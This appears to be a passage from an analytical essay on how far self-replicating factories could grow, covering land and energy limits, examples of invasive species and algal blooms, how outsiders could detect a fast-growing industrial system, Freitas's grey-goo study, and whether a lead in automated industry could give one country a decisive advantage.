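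log₂(149,000,000 / 15,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings

At the recent pace of one doubling every two years, this would take about 27 years. It would take 13 years with a doubling every year and seven months with one every 16 days. The first five doublings would only bring solar power up to the world's present energy use.

Nobody could use all the land, but the number of doublings depends only weakly on how much is available. Leaving two-thirds of it for farms, forests, cities and ice reduces the number by only 1.6. Today's solar farms leave gaps between rows of panels, and keeping them would remove about one more doubling. Floating panels on every ocean would add 1.8.

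A single country would reach its limit earlier than the whole world. The United States has about 6 per cent of the world's land, so it would run out of space about four doublings sooner. Binder's panels deliver 40 watts per square metre, so that much land could supply about 360 terawatts, or 20 times what the world uses today. One large country could therefore outgrow the rest of the world's present industry without running out of land, although it would have to cover much of its territory with panels and machinery.

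### Growth in open space

Away from a planet, a system can spread in three dimensions. If its machines travel at speed v, they can occupy at most a sphere of radius vt after time t, so their number grows at most as the cube of time. The changeover radius is then 3v/λ, because a sphere's volume grows proportionally three times as fast as its radius. Freitas and Merkle consider interstellar probes that travel at a tenth of the speed of light and multiply at a rate of 1/500 per year. Their exponential growth would end at a radius of about 150 light years. *Genetic mixing and demixing on expanding spherical frontiers* reports a similar changeover in three-dimensional bacterial colonies, whose radius eventually grows at a steady speed because mainly the outermost cells multiply. Even cubic growth can't continue forever, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond about 16 billion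 light years permanently out of reach, according to *Space races*.

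## What happened when fast-growing species met their limits?

Introduced species and blooms of algae and seaweed show how much replicators multiply before something stops them. Some starting figures are rough because nobody counted at the time.

| Species and place | Start | Early doubling time | Peak | Doublings | What ended the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant salvinia, a floating fern, on Lake Kariba in southern Africa | A few plants, 1959 | Days | 1,000 km², 1962 | About 30 from one square metre | Waves and falling nutrients |
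| Rabbits in Australia | 24 in 1859 | About 5 months | 600 million by 1950 | 25 | Distance and food, then a virus |
| Zebra mussels in the Hudson River, New York | Unknown, first seen in 1991 | Not measured | 550 billion, 1992 | Unknown | Shortage of food |
| *Emiliania huxleyi*, an alga, in the North Atlantic | About 10,000 cells per litre | About 1 day | Several million cells per litre, within weeks | About 9 | Probably viruses |
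| Reindeer on St Matthew Island, Alaska | 29 in 1944 | 2.4 years | 6,000 in 1963 | 8 | A severe winter on overgrazed land |
| *Sargassum*, a floating seaweed, in the tropical Atlantic | Unknown, first large bloom in 2011 | 12 to 17 days | 38 million tonnes, July 2025 | About 3 in the yearly peak | Growth continues, with heavy losses every year |

The number of times a population doubles before reaching its limit depends on its starting size and on how many individuals its surroundings can support. St Matthew Island is small, so reindeer filled it in eight doublings.

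### Liebig's law of the minimum

Liebig's law, named after the nineteenth-century German chemist Justus von Liebig, holds that growth depends on whichever essential input is scarcest relative to need, so adding more of anything else makes no difference.

The spring bloom in the North Atlantic is an example. Winter storms bring nutrients to the surface, and diatoms, single-celled algae with glassy shells, multiply as soon as there is enough light. The table uses typical round figures. One unit of diatoms is the amount that contains one micromole of phosphorus.

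| Nutrient | Micromoles per litre of seawater | Micromoles per unit of diatoms | Units a litre can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate | 12 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Phosphate | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Silicate | 6 | 15 | 0.4 |

The diatoms stop growing at 0.4 units, when the silicate runs out, although more than 40 per cent of the nitrate is still in the water. Doubling the nitrate would not produce more diatoms. With twice as much silicate, they would reach 0.75 units before the nitrate ran out, so removing the first shortage allows less than one further doubling of the population.

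Algae that don't need silicon can use the nutrients that the diatoms leave behind. One of them is *Emiliania huxleyi*, whose chalky plates turn the sea so pale that its blooms are visible from satellites. In 2014 the oceanographer Yoav Lehahn and his colleagues reported tracking one such bloom by satellite. It produced about 24,000 tonnes of organic carbon, two-thirds of which disappeared within a week. Water samples contained high levels of a virus that infects this alga. Small animals also eat the algae, so the virus may not have acted alone. But it had a great advantage over them, because an infected cell releases hundreds of new viruses when it bursts, and in a dense bloom they don't have far to drift to the next cell.

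### Running out of surface and food

The fern *Salvinia natans* can double its mass in two days, according to *Trace element accumulation in Salvinia natans*. At that rate, one square metre of it would cover 1,000 square kilometres in 60 days. Giant salvinia, a larger relative from Brazil, took about three years to cover that much of Lake Kariba, then a new reservoir. This was roughly a fifth of the lake. Waves on open water broke up the mats and kept them from spreading further. The mats later shrank as the nutrients from the flooded soil and plants ran out.

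*Endocide-Induced Abnormal Growth Forms of Invasive Giant Salvinia (Salvinia molesta)* reports that an imported Brazilian weevil brought the fern giant salvinia under control in Australia in 1980–81. The weevil doesn't tolerate cold, though, and works poorly in cooler places. In India, finding the right insect took a long time. Botanists noticed the fern there in 1955, and *Role of Biological Control in Management of Invasive Exotic Arthropod Pests* reports that a grasshopper released in 1974 had little effect. The weevil, released in 1983, gave excellent control.

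Control is rarely permanent. In 2016 the fern salvinia spread further than ever before at a waterhole in Australia's Kakadu National Park. Managers released weevils and closed the site to tourists, who might have carried the fern elsewhere. *Improving wetland management through First Nations’ knowledge and a spatial visualisation tool* found less salvinia from 2017 onwards, but it was still common in parts of the waterhole.

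Zebra mussels reached their limit sooner. They eat by filtering algae out of the water, and a female can release hundreds of thousands of eggs a year. The ecologist David Strayer and his colleagues first saw them in the Hudson in 1991. By the end of 1992 there were about 550 billion, enough to filter the entire freshwater part of the tidal river every few days. The amount of algae fell by about 85 per cent. After that the mussel population rose and fell every few years, apparently because the adults left too little food for their larvae. Blue crabs and other predators began to kill many more of the adults only after a decade or so.

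### Rabbits, a virus and resistance

The rabbits that overran Australia came from a single shipment that a settler, Thomas Austin, received from England on Christmas Day 1859. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) compared the genes of 62 rabbits from across the mainland and found that 57 belonged to one closely related group. Austin's 24 rabbits had become thousands within three years. If that means 3,000, they doubled about every five months, and at that pace they would have reached 600 million little more than ten years after they arrived. They did not reach that number until 1950, according to *Rabbit Biocontrol*, a page by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency.

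Distance limited the growth of Australia's rabbit population. Rabbits spread at about 100 kilometres a year, a record for an introduced mammal. At that speed, with a doubling time of five months, the changeover radius is about 120 kilometres. Beyond that radius, the population could grow only as fast as it reached new land. Food and trapping also held numbers down. The National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced* attributes the high numbers of the late 1940s to several years of good rain and to the Second World War, which left fewer people to set traps and mend fences.

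In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which comes from South American relatives of the rabbit. Mosquitoes spread it, and it reduced rabbit numbers by more than 90 per cent. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) collects 45 years of tests in which researchers infected wild rabbits. The original strain killed over 99 per cent of rabbits at first, but by 1961 it killed only 71 per cent of those from one district in Victoria. Milder strains had also appeared within two years of the virus's release.

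As rabbits became resistant, their numbers partly recovered and food became scarce again. In the late 1960s a fifth of the young rabbits at one site survived the disease but died soon after, apparently of hunger. Scientists then introduced fleas that carried the virus in winter, and in the 1990s a second virus arrived. A new variant of that virus cut numbers by another 60 per cent between 2014 and 2018, and *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia* found that most of the sites it followed until 2022 had not recovered. CSIRO's *Biological control of rabbits* puts today's population at a fraction of its pre-1950 size.

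### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 24 female and five male reindeer on St Matthew, an uninhabited island of 332 square kilometres with no wolves. The herd grew by 34 per cent a year until 1957 and then by 28 per cent a year until 1963, when it reached 6,000. That winter nearly all of them died. In 1966 the biologist David Klein found 42 survivors, only one of them male, and the herd later died out.

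Many biologists have cited these reindeer as a population that outgrew its food. Klein had expected trouble. In the Geophysical Institute's *When reindeer paradise turned purgatory*, he recalls that in 1963 the animals "were really hammering the lichens", their main winter food. The animals were also smaller than in 1957. Klein blamed the combination of food supply and weather.

Miller, Barry and Calvert (2005), in *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited*, attribute the crash to weather alone. They found that there were about 60 calves per 100 cows in both 1957 and 1963. Klein had reported a fall from 75 to 60, but they found that the 75 came from a small, biased sample. The herd's growth may not have slowed. With so many females at the start, the herd could have grown exceptionally fast for two years, and steady growth of 28 per cent a year after that would account for every later count.

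They also point out that when reindeer run out of food, the herd usually shrinks over several years, as it did on nearby St Paul Island after 1938. But snow and ice can kill most of a herd in one winter, even when few animals share the food. The number of caribou on one Canadian island fell by 83 per cent in a winter that began with only three animals per 100 square kilometres.

This is good evidence that food had not yet slowed the herd's growth. It is weaker evidence that a herd with plenty of lichen would also have lost 99 per cent, because nobody recorded the snow and ice on St Matthew that winter. Miller and colleagues expected the loss of lichen to limit the herd eventually. Whether or not a lack of lichen contributed to the collapse, someone who looked only at the growth rate in the summer of 1963 would have seen no sign that it was coming.

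The damage to the lichen lasted much longer than the reindeer herd. *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming* (Klein and Shulski, 2009) compared St Matthew with a neighbouring island that reindeer never reached. In 1985 St Matthew had 6 per cent as much lichen as its neighbour, and in 2005 it still had only 12 per cent, partly because the climate had become warmer and drier.

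### The Atlantic *Sargassum* belt

*Sargassum*, a seaweed that drifts on the open ocean, has formed a belt from West Africa to the Gulf of Mexico since 2011. Researchers disagree about the belt's origin. *Tracing the origin of tropical North Atlantic Sargassum blooms to West Africa* uses a model of currents and winds to place the source off the African coast. *Nutrient and arsenic biogeochemistry of Sargassum in the western Atlantic* describes the older theory that unusual winds in 2009–10 carried the seaweed out of the Sargasso Sea.

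*Microbial community dynamics mediate rapid biomass loss and phosphorus recycling* reports that Sargassum seaweed grows by 4 to 6 per cent a day, doubling every 12 to 17 days. At 5 per cent, one tonne would become 84 million tonnes in a year, more than twice the record size of the Sargassum belt. The belt as a whole has doubled only about every five years or slightly faster, according to an oceanographer in NASA's *Sizing Up the Sargassum Belt*. It grows in spring and early summer, then loses most of what it gained.

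The Great Atlantic Sargassum belt reached a record 38 million tonnes in July 2025. In July 2026 it weighed 27 million tonnes (PBS News' *Huge blankets of seaweed are smothering coastlines from the Caribbean to Mexico* (2026)). It was already shrinking by then, although the amount in the Gulf was a record for the month. Some of the 2025 seaweed had survived the winter and helped start the 2026 bloom, according to WUSF's *Great Atlantic Sargassum seaweed belt will not produce a second record year* (2026). One year below the record is not enough evidence that the belt has reached its limit.

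Washing ashore removes little of the seaweed. At 5 per cent growth a day, 27 million tonnes would add 1.35 million tonnes daily, but in recent summers only a little more than 70,000 tonnes a day have reached the coasts. Slower growth, sinking and decay must account for the rest of the difference between that potential growth and the actual increase.

Nutrients may explain part of the belt's long-term growth. *İki kıta arasında dev şerit, okyanusu boydan boya kapladı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes a study in which the seaweed's nitrogen content rose by 55 per cent between 1980 and 2020, and its ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus by 50 per cent. Those figures imply that its phosphorus content hardly changed. If nitrogen was once the scarcest nutrient, phosphorus could run short next.

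Conditions have not improved everywhere. *Dramatic decline of Sargassum in the north Sargasso Sea since 2015* reports that the seaweed has become much scarcer in the northern Sargasso Sea, possibly because warmer water in the Gulf of Mexico reduced the supply from there.

### How often do introductions succeed?

All these species succeeded. The ecologist Mark Williamson and his colleagues proposed a "tens rule" for introduced species in general, under which about one imported species in ten appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest.

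Later tests found much higher success rates. In 2005 Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer examined freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people moved between Europe and North America. About half of the introduced species established themselves, and about half of those spread, so about one in four succeeded at both steps instead of one in a hundred. In a 2018 review, Jeschke and Petr Pyšek suggested success rates of about 50 per cent at each step for vertebrates and 25 per cent for plants and invertebrates.

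Even these rates may be too high, because failed introductions often leave no record. The rates are also per species, not per attempt. Rabbits count as a success in Australia, but people had been bringing them there since 1788, and for 70 years they either died out or stayed near where they were released. Alves and colleagues think Austin's rabbits spread because they were partly wild, while the earlier ones were mostly tame breeds with traits such as floppy ears.

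Long delays of this kind are common. In 1995 the ecologist Ingo Kowarik found that trees and shrubs introduced to the Brandenburg region of Germany took an average of 147 years to start spreading. Some species spread only after a better-adapted variety appears or the environment changes. But some of these delays may only be slow exponential growth that nobody noticed while the population was small. A tree population that doubles every 15 years takes 150 years to grow a thousandfold.

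### Would machines meet the same limits?

A machine system has a great advantage over these species because its designers can change what it needs. Diatoms can make their shells only from silicon, so they stop growing when it runs out, but engineers who ran short of copper could switch to aluminium for most wiring. They could also store supplies for a bad winter or stop expanding before they exhausted a resource. Rabbits needed about ten years and enormous losses to become noticeably resistant to a virus, whereas engineers could correct a weakness in every machine they built from then on.

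Machines have the disadvantage of needing many more inputs. A diatom bloom can end when any one of a handful of nutrients runs out, but US industry uses 84 elements, as well as chips, pure chemicals and thousands of kinds of parts. By Liebig's law, a shortage of any one of these can stop growth if there is no substitute. After engineers solve one shortage, the machines may also less than double before they meet the next, as the diatoms would with extra silicate.

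A new kind of machine would have no natural predators or diseases, like a species that has left its enemies behind. People could still fight it, as they fought rabbits and salvinia. Scientists in India released the weevil 28 years after botanists first noticed salvinia there, and a factory that doubled every year would have grown 268 million-fold in that time. But much of the delay came from finding an insect that would eat the fern. A government could immediately cut off a factory's electricity or imported chips, unless the factory already made its own or its owner could defend it.

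## How many doublings lead from a seed factory to world scale, and could they be hidden?

A government can cut off a factory's electricity or chips only if it notices the factory in time. The time it has depends on how many doublings the seed needs to reach a size that matters and on when the growth first looks unusual.

### Counting the doublings

Human-made mass, meaning every building, road, machine and other object still in use, reached about 1.1 trillion tonnes around 2020, as Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimated. A 100-tonne seed would match it after

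log₂(1,100,000,000,000 / 100) ≈ 33.4 doublings

Most of that mass is concrete and gravel, which a factory system would not need to match. The table adds some lower targets.

| Target | Mass | Doublings from 100 tonnes | Time at one doubling a year | One a month | One every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year's world steel output | 1.9 billion tonnes | 24.2 | 24 years | 2.0 years | 13 months |
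| All the world's machinery | Very roughly 5 billion tonnes | 25.6 | 26 years | 2.1 years | 13 months |
| Human-made mass added in a year | 30 billion tonnes | 28.2 | 28 years | 2.3 years | 15 months |
| All human-made mass | 1.1 trillion tonnes | 33.4 | 33 years | 2.8 years | 18 months |

The machinery figure is a guess, based on the assumptions that about 40 billion tonnes of metal are now in use and that an eighth of it is in machines. If the figure is off by a factor of two, the number of doublings changes by only one.

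Elhacham and colleagues estimate that human-made mass was about 35 billion tonnes in 1900, so its last five doublings took 120 years. At the four to eight months per doubling that Binder gives in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, 33.4 doublings would take 11 to 22 years.

A seed ten times as heavy saves 3.3 doublings. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* likewise says that a larger initial investment lets a whole economy reach every later size sooner, but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

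### How much warning would there be?

If growth stays exponential, the time between noticing a system and its reaching some target size is

warning time = doubling time × log₂(target size / size when noticed)

An observer who notices the system at 1 per cent of the target has 6.6 doublings left. Those doublings take more than six years at one doubling a year, under seven months at one a month, and 106 days at one every 16 days. A system growing from 100 tonnes to 1.1 trillion tonnes spends four-fifths of the time below 1 per cent of the target.

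Detecting the system at 0.01 per cent of the target instead of 1 per cent only doubles the warning time, and halving the doubling time cancels that gain.

### What would an observer notice?

The next table gives rough demands for systems of three sizes, based on the land per tonne of NASA's lunar design and 50 megajoules of energy per kilogram of new machinery. Each tonne of machinery is assumed to need ten tonnes of ore, fuel and other supplies, delivered in 20-tonne lorries.

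| Size | Land | Power at one doubling a year | Power at one every 16 days | Lorry loads at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes | 1 hectare | 110 kilowatts | 2.5 megawatts | 1 a week |
| 100,000 tonnes (10 doublings) | 11 km² | 110 megawatts | 2.5 gigawatts | 140 a day |
| 100 million tonnes (20 doublings) | 11,000 km² | 110 gigawatts | 2.5 terawatts | 140,000 a day |

At 100 tonnes, the system would look like an ordinary engineering works. At 100,000 tonnes, it would use as much electricity as about 90,000 American homes. The power company, the planning authority, the suppliers and anyone with satellite photographs would know about the site, but many steelworks and data centres are just as large. At 100 million tonnes and one doubling a year, the system would need about as much electricity as Japan and as much land as Jamaica, which would be impossible to hide.

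For the first ten doublings or so, the difficulty is recognising the system for what it is. A single observation shows only an industrial site of a certain size, but yearly observations show its power, land and deliveries doubling each time. Suppliers of any imported parts would also see their orders double.

Heat could also reveal a system. One as dense as NASA's design would warm its surface by less than 2 °C if it doubled every year. If it doubled every 16 days, it would release about 220 watts per square metre and could warm its surface by some 30 °C in still air. An infrared satellite could easily detect such a site, though the site would look much like a steelworks.

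These demands apply to a system on one site that makes nearly everything it needs. The owner may also not want to hide it. Building factories is legal, and Forethought points out that a country could outgrow the others without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm.

### How outsiders found secret plants

The closest historical comparison is with uranium enrichment plants, which raise the share of the isotope that bombs and most reactors use. Governments have built several in secret.

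In late 1942 the US Army began to take over about 240 square kilometres of Tennessee for the enrichment works at Oak Ridge. By 1945 some 75,000 people lived there, and the plants used roughly 1 per cent of the country's electricity. People nearby knew the project was enormous, but very few knew what the plants made, and Germany and Japan apparently never found out.

The Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project mainly through people. George Koval, an American soldier who worked for Soviet military intelligence, arrived at Oak Ridge in 1944, and his job measuring radiation gave him access to much of the site. Two years earlier, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had noticed that American and British physicists no longer published anything about nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

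Spending also attracted attention. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, asked about the same project's huge plutonium plant in Washington State. The Secretary of War asked him to drop the matter, and he did.

Outsiders have used electricity supply to get an idea of a plant's size. In 1958 an analyst working with the CIA found a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals power grid. He and his colleagues used it to work out the grid's layout and how much power went to the region's nuclear plants. By then, the main enrichment plant there had been running for about nine years.

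| Later plant | Who revealed it | When | What outsiders had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | An Iranian opposition group | August 2002, before it enriched uranium | Informants, then commercial satellite photographs |
| Fordow, Iran | The US, British and French governments | September 2009, before it enriched uranium | Several years of secret intelligence |
| Yongbyon, North Korea | North Korea, which showed it to visiting American scientists | November 2010, about 18 months after work began | Satellite photographs of the building, but not of the 2,000 centrifuges inside |

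The new plant at Yongbyon surprised the visitors even though the site was already one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. In eighteen months, a factory that doubled every year would grow less than threefold, one that doubled every month would grow 262,000-fold, and one that doubled every 16 days could grow from 100 tonnes to the mass of everything people have built.

These cases may make detection look easier than it is, because they leave out any plants that outsiders never found. But an enrichment plant can be useful without growing, while a factory system has to keep growing, so its demands for land, power and supplies rise until someone notices.

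### Freitas's study of runaway replicators

Much smaller replicators could double far faster than any factory. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how quickly microscopic machines could turn the living world into copies of themselves, a scenario better known as "grey goo". He wanted to know whether anyone would notice in time.

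He made three main assumptions:

- The simplest such machine has about 70 million atoms and copies itself in 100 seconds.
- Making a kilogram of these machines releases 100 megajoules of heat.
- All living things together weigh 5 trillion tonnes. Their carbon is enough for 1.2 trillion tonnes of machines.

With no other limit, a single machine would reach that total in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. But the machines would heat the planet as they multiplied. Freitas calculated the shortest time in which they could complete their last doubling without exceeding a given temperature:

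shortest time = heat released / (heat the Earth radiates at that temperature − sunlight absorbed)

| Warming | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92 °C, to the boiling point of water | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The last column uses Drexler's theoretical minimum, and Freitas knew of no design that came close to it. Plants and other photosynthetic organisms use about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they take up.

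In the case with 19 °C of warming, the machines would reach the heat limit when they weighed 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of all living matter. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months instead of less than half an hour. Freitas concluded that the machines would either heat the Earth enough for people to notice or multiply slowly enough to allow a defence.

His warning times look too long. He applies the 100 megajoules to the whole mass of living things, although less than a quarter of it would become machines and the last doubling would make only half of those. If the 100 megajoules refers to finished machines, as he says, the last doubling with 4 °C of warming would take about two months instead of 19. Elhacham and colleagues put the mass of living things, including water, at only 2.2 trillion tonnes, which would shorten the last doubling further.

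A larger problem is that warming gives useful warning only if the machines replicate slowly. In a mailing-list post, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) argued that once the warming was noticeable, six or seven more doublings would heat the Earth to 100 °C. At 100 seconds per doubling, that would take about 10 to 12 minutes.

By Freitas's equation, it would take only a little over five doublings. But the temperature would lag behind the heat output. From Freitas's figures for heat capacity, living matter would take well over an hour to reach the boiling point if it kept all the heat, and the whole atmosphere would take about two weeks. Finney's objection still holds, because Freitas assumed that the machines would limit their heat output to avoid cooking the living matter they consume, and machines that didn't would kill nearly everything before anyone could respond.

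Freitas also considered machines that float in the air, live on sunlight and carbon dioxide, and copy themselves every 46 minutes. Instruments could detect them once they blocked 1 per cent of sunlight, and 3.5 hours later they would block nearly all of it. He thought dust monitors might eventually detect them at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass, but this would extend the warning to only about 14 hours.

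He therefore recommended preparing in advance. Satellites should continuously watch the Earth in infrared for unexplained hot spots, and defenders should regularly sample soil, air and water. They should also have defensive machines ready, preferably ones that can't replicate. He thought defenders have an advantage because disabling a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. He also called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with free-foraging artificial replicators.

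Nobody has built anything like these machines, and the copying time of 100 seconds is a theoretical estimate. The study's more useful result is that faster replicators are easier to notice, because they release more heat at a given size, but leave less time to act.

### The case for a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares a leader's head start with the speed of the change. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days, a project a few months ahead would finish before its rivals had begun, but if the change took years, its rivals would have time to catch up.

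Forethought applies this reasoning to factories and concludes that a fast industrial explosion could quickly give the leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, from artillery shells to drones, and would need no workers to make them and ever fewer soldiers to use them. A country with few people could then defeat a much more populous one.

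Equal exponential growth leaves the ratio between two economies unchanged, so Forethought relies on a different kind of growth. It expects the growth rate itself to rise with the size of the economy, because a larger economy makes more robots and does more research. If the growth rate is k times the output Y, then

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose two separate blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001. At first the larger bloc grows by 6 per cent a year and the smaller by 4 per cent. After 15 years their outputs are 600 and 100, so a lead of 1.5 to 1 has become 6 to 1. In the formula, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite less than two years later, so some resource limit must stop it first.

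The argument depends on whether a larger economy grows faster. In Binder's calculations, the growth rate depends on how much equipment each industry needs, and a country twice as large with the same technology grows at the same rate. Size helps only if it leads to better technology that rivals don't get.

Forethought's second argument is that a country could take unclaimed resources, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would dominate economically. But Forethought thinks space would only secure a dominance the country already had, unless a modest lead let it take nearly everything.

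### What is a two-year lead worth?

If two countries build the same automated industry but one starts earlier, the ratio between them when the second one starts is

ratio = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If production doubles every year, a two-year lead gives the leader 2² = 4 times the rival's production, which is Binder's figure. After that, the ratio depends on how fast the rival grows. The table shows the ratio if the leader keeps doubling every year.

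| Years after the rival starts | Rival doubles every year | Rival doubles every two years | Rival doubles every eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 32 | 0.5 |

Shorter doubling times make short leads far more valuable. A six-month lead gives a ratio of only 1.4 with yearly doubling, but 64 with monthly doubling and about 2,700 with doubling every 16 days.

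These ratios compare only the automated industries. Suppose each country also has 100 units of ordinary industry and starts with 1 unit of automated industry. With yearly doubling, the leader has 104 units in total when its rival starts, and the rival has 101, so the leader is only 3 per cent ahead. Five years later the leader has 228 units to the rival's 132, and the ratio of their totals approaches four only gradually. For several years the rival has nearly as much industry as the leader and can foresee the leader's growing advantage.

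AI might give the leader a large gain before it has many robots. Forethought estimates that AI instructions could double manual workers' productivity, better management could triple firms' productivity, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Together, it says, these changes could raise physical output about tenfold, or by more than three doublings. That is probably too high for existing factories, which would need far more machines and materials to produce ten times as much. Rivals could also buy similar AI.

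### How could rivals respond?

**Other countries could combine.** The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded freely with one another, they would form a bloc three times as large, and by Forethought's own argument the larger bloc would grow faster. One country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks this is possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

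Such an alliance might be unstable. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to join. Forethought replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold an alliance together, and that a single country's government can stop its own regions from breaking away.

The objection Forethought finds most convincing is that rivals could copy the leader's technology. The leader has to invent each technology, while its rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, hire away engineers or steal designs. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to those factories, so many of the first self-replicating robots would be abroad. A government could ban such sales only at great cost to its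 own companies.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulated a leader and a follower under thousands of different assumptions. In some runs, copying and slow investment eroded the lead. In others, the leader reinvested its gains and learned from wider use of its AI, and a modest lead grew into lasting dominance even without self-improving AI. The follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small. The model assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably.

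**Other countries could refuse supplies.** No country makes every part it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries. Forethought imagines that a complete break in trade could cut everyone's output to a third. A country whose output doubles every year would need 19 months to recover, while one whose output doubles every 16 days would need only 25 days. This assumes the country can still grow at full speed without the missing parts. If it can't make the chips for its robots, growth stops until it learns how.

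**Other countries could attack** the mines, smelters and power stations, which are large and can't move. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. A commenter on Forethought's article thought that even a small nation could outgrow the world with a big enough head start in AI, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. That is a big assumption, because a country about to overtake all the others would give them a reason to do both.

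Detection doesn't guarantee a quick response, however. In June 2025, the United States bombed Natanz and Fordow, 23 and 16 years after outsiders had revealed them, although others had sabotaged Natanz in the meantime. A factory that doubled every year would grow 65,000-fold in 16 years. Attacking a country with nuclear weapons would also be far more dangerous.

**The leader's rivals could rely on the weapons they already have.** The leader would have to switch from making machine tools and solar panels to making weapons, then get those weapons where it needs them. If it stopped growing for a year, it could make weapons weighing nearly as much as its whole industry, but a rival that doubled its industry in that year would cut a fourfold lead to twofold. A large advantage in production may also take years to decide a war. In 1944 the Allies made 2.8 times as many combat munitions as Germany,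 Japan and their partners, but the fighting continued until the following summer.

The quality of weapons might matter more than their number. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* suggests that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from the time economies have recently taken to double, which is about 30 years. But building twice as many of today's factories would not by itself give a country that lead. The country would also have to spend much of the extra output on research and keep the results from its rivals.

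A rival with nuclear weapons can threaten terrible damage even if it has few factories. To prevail, the leader would need a way to destroy or intercept nearly all of those weapons, and it might not find one no matter how many times its factories double.
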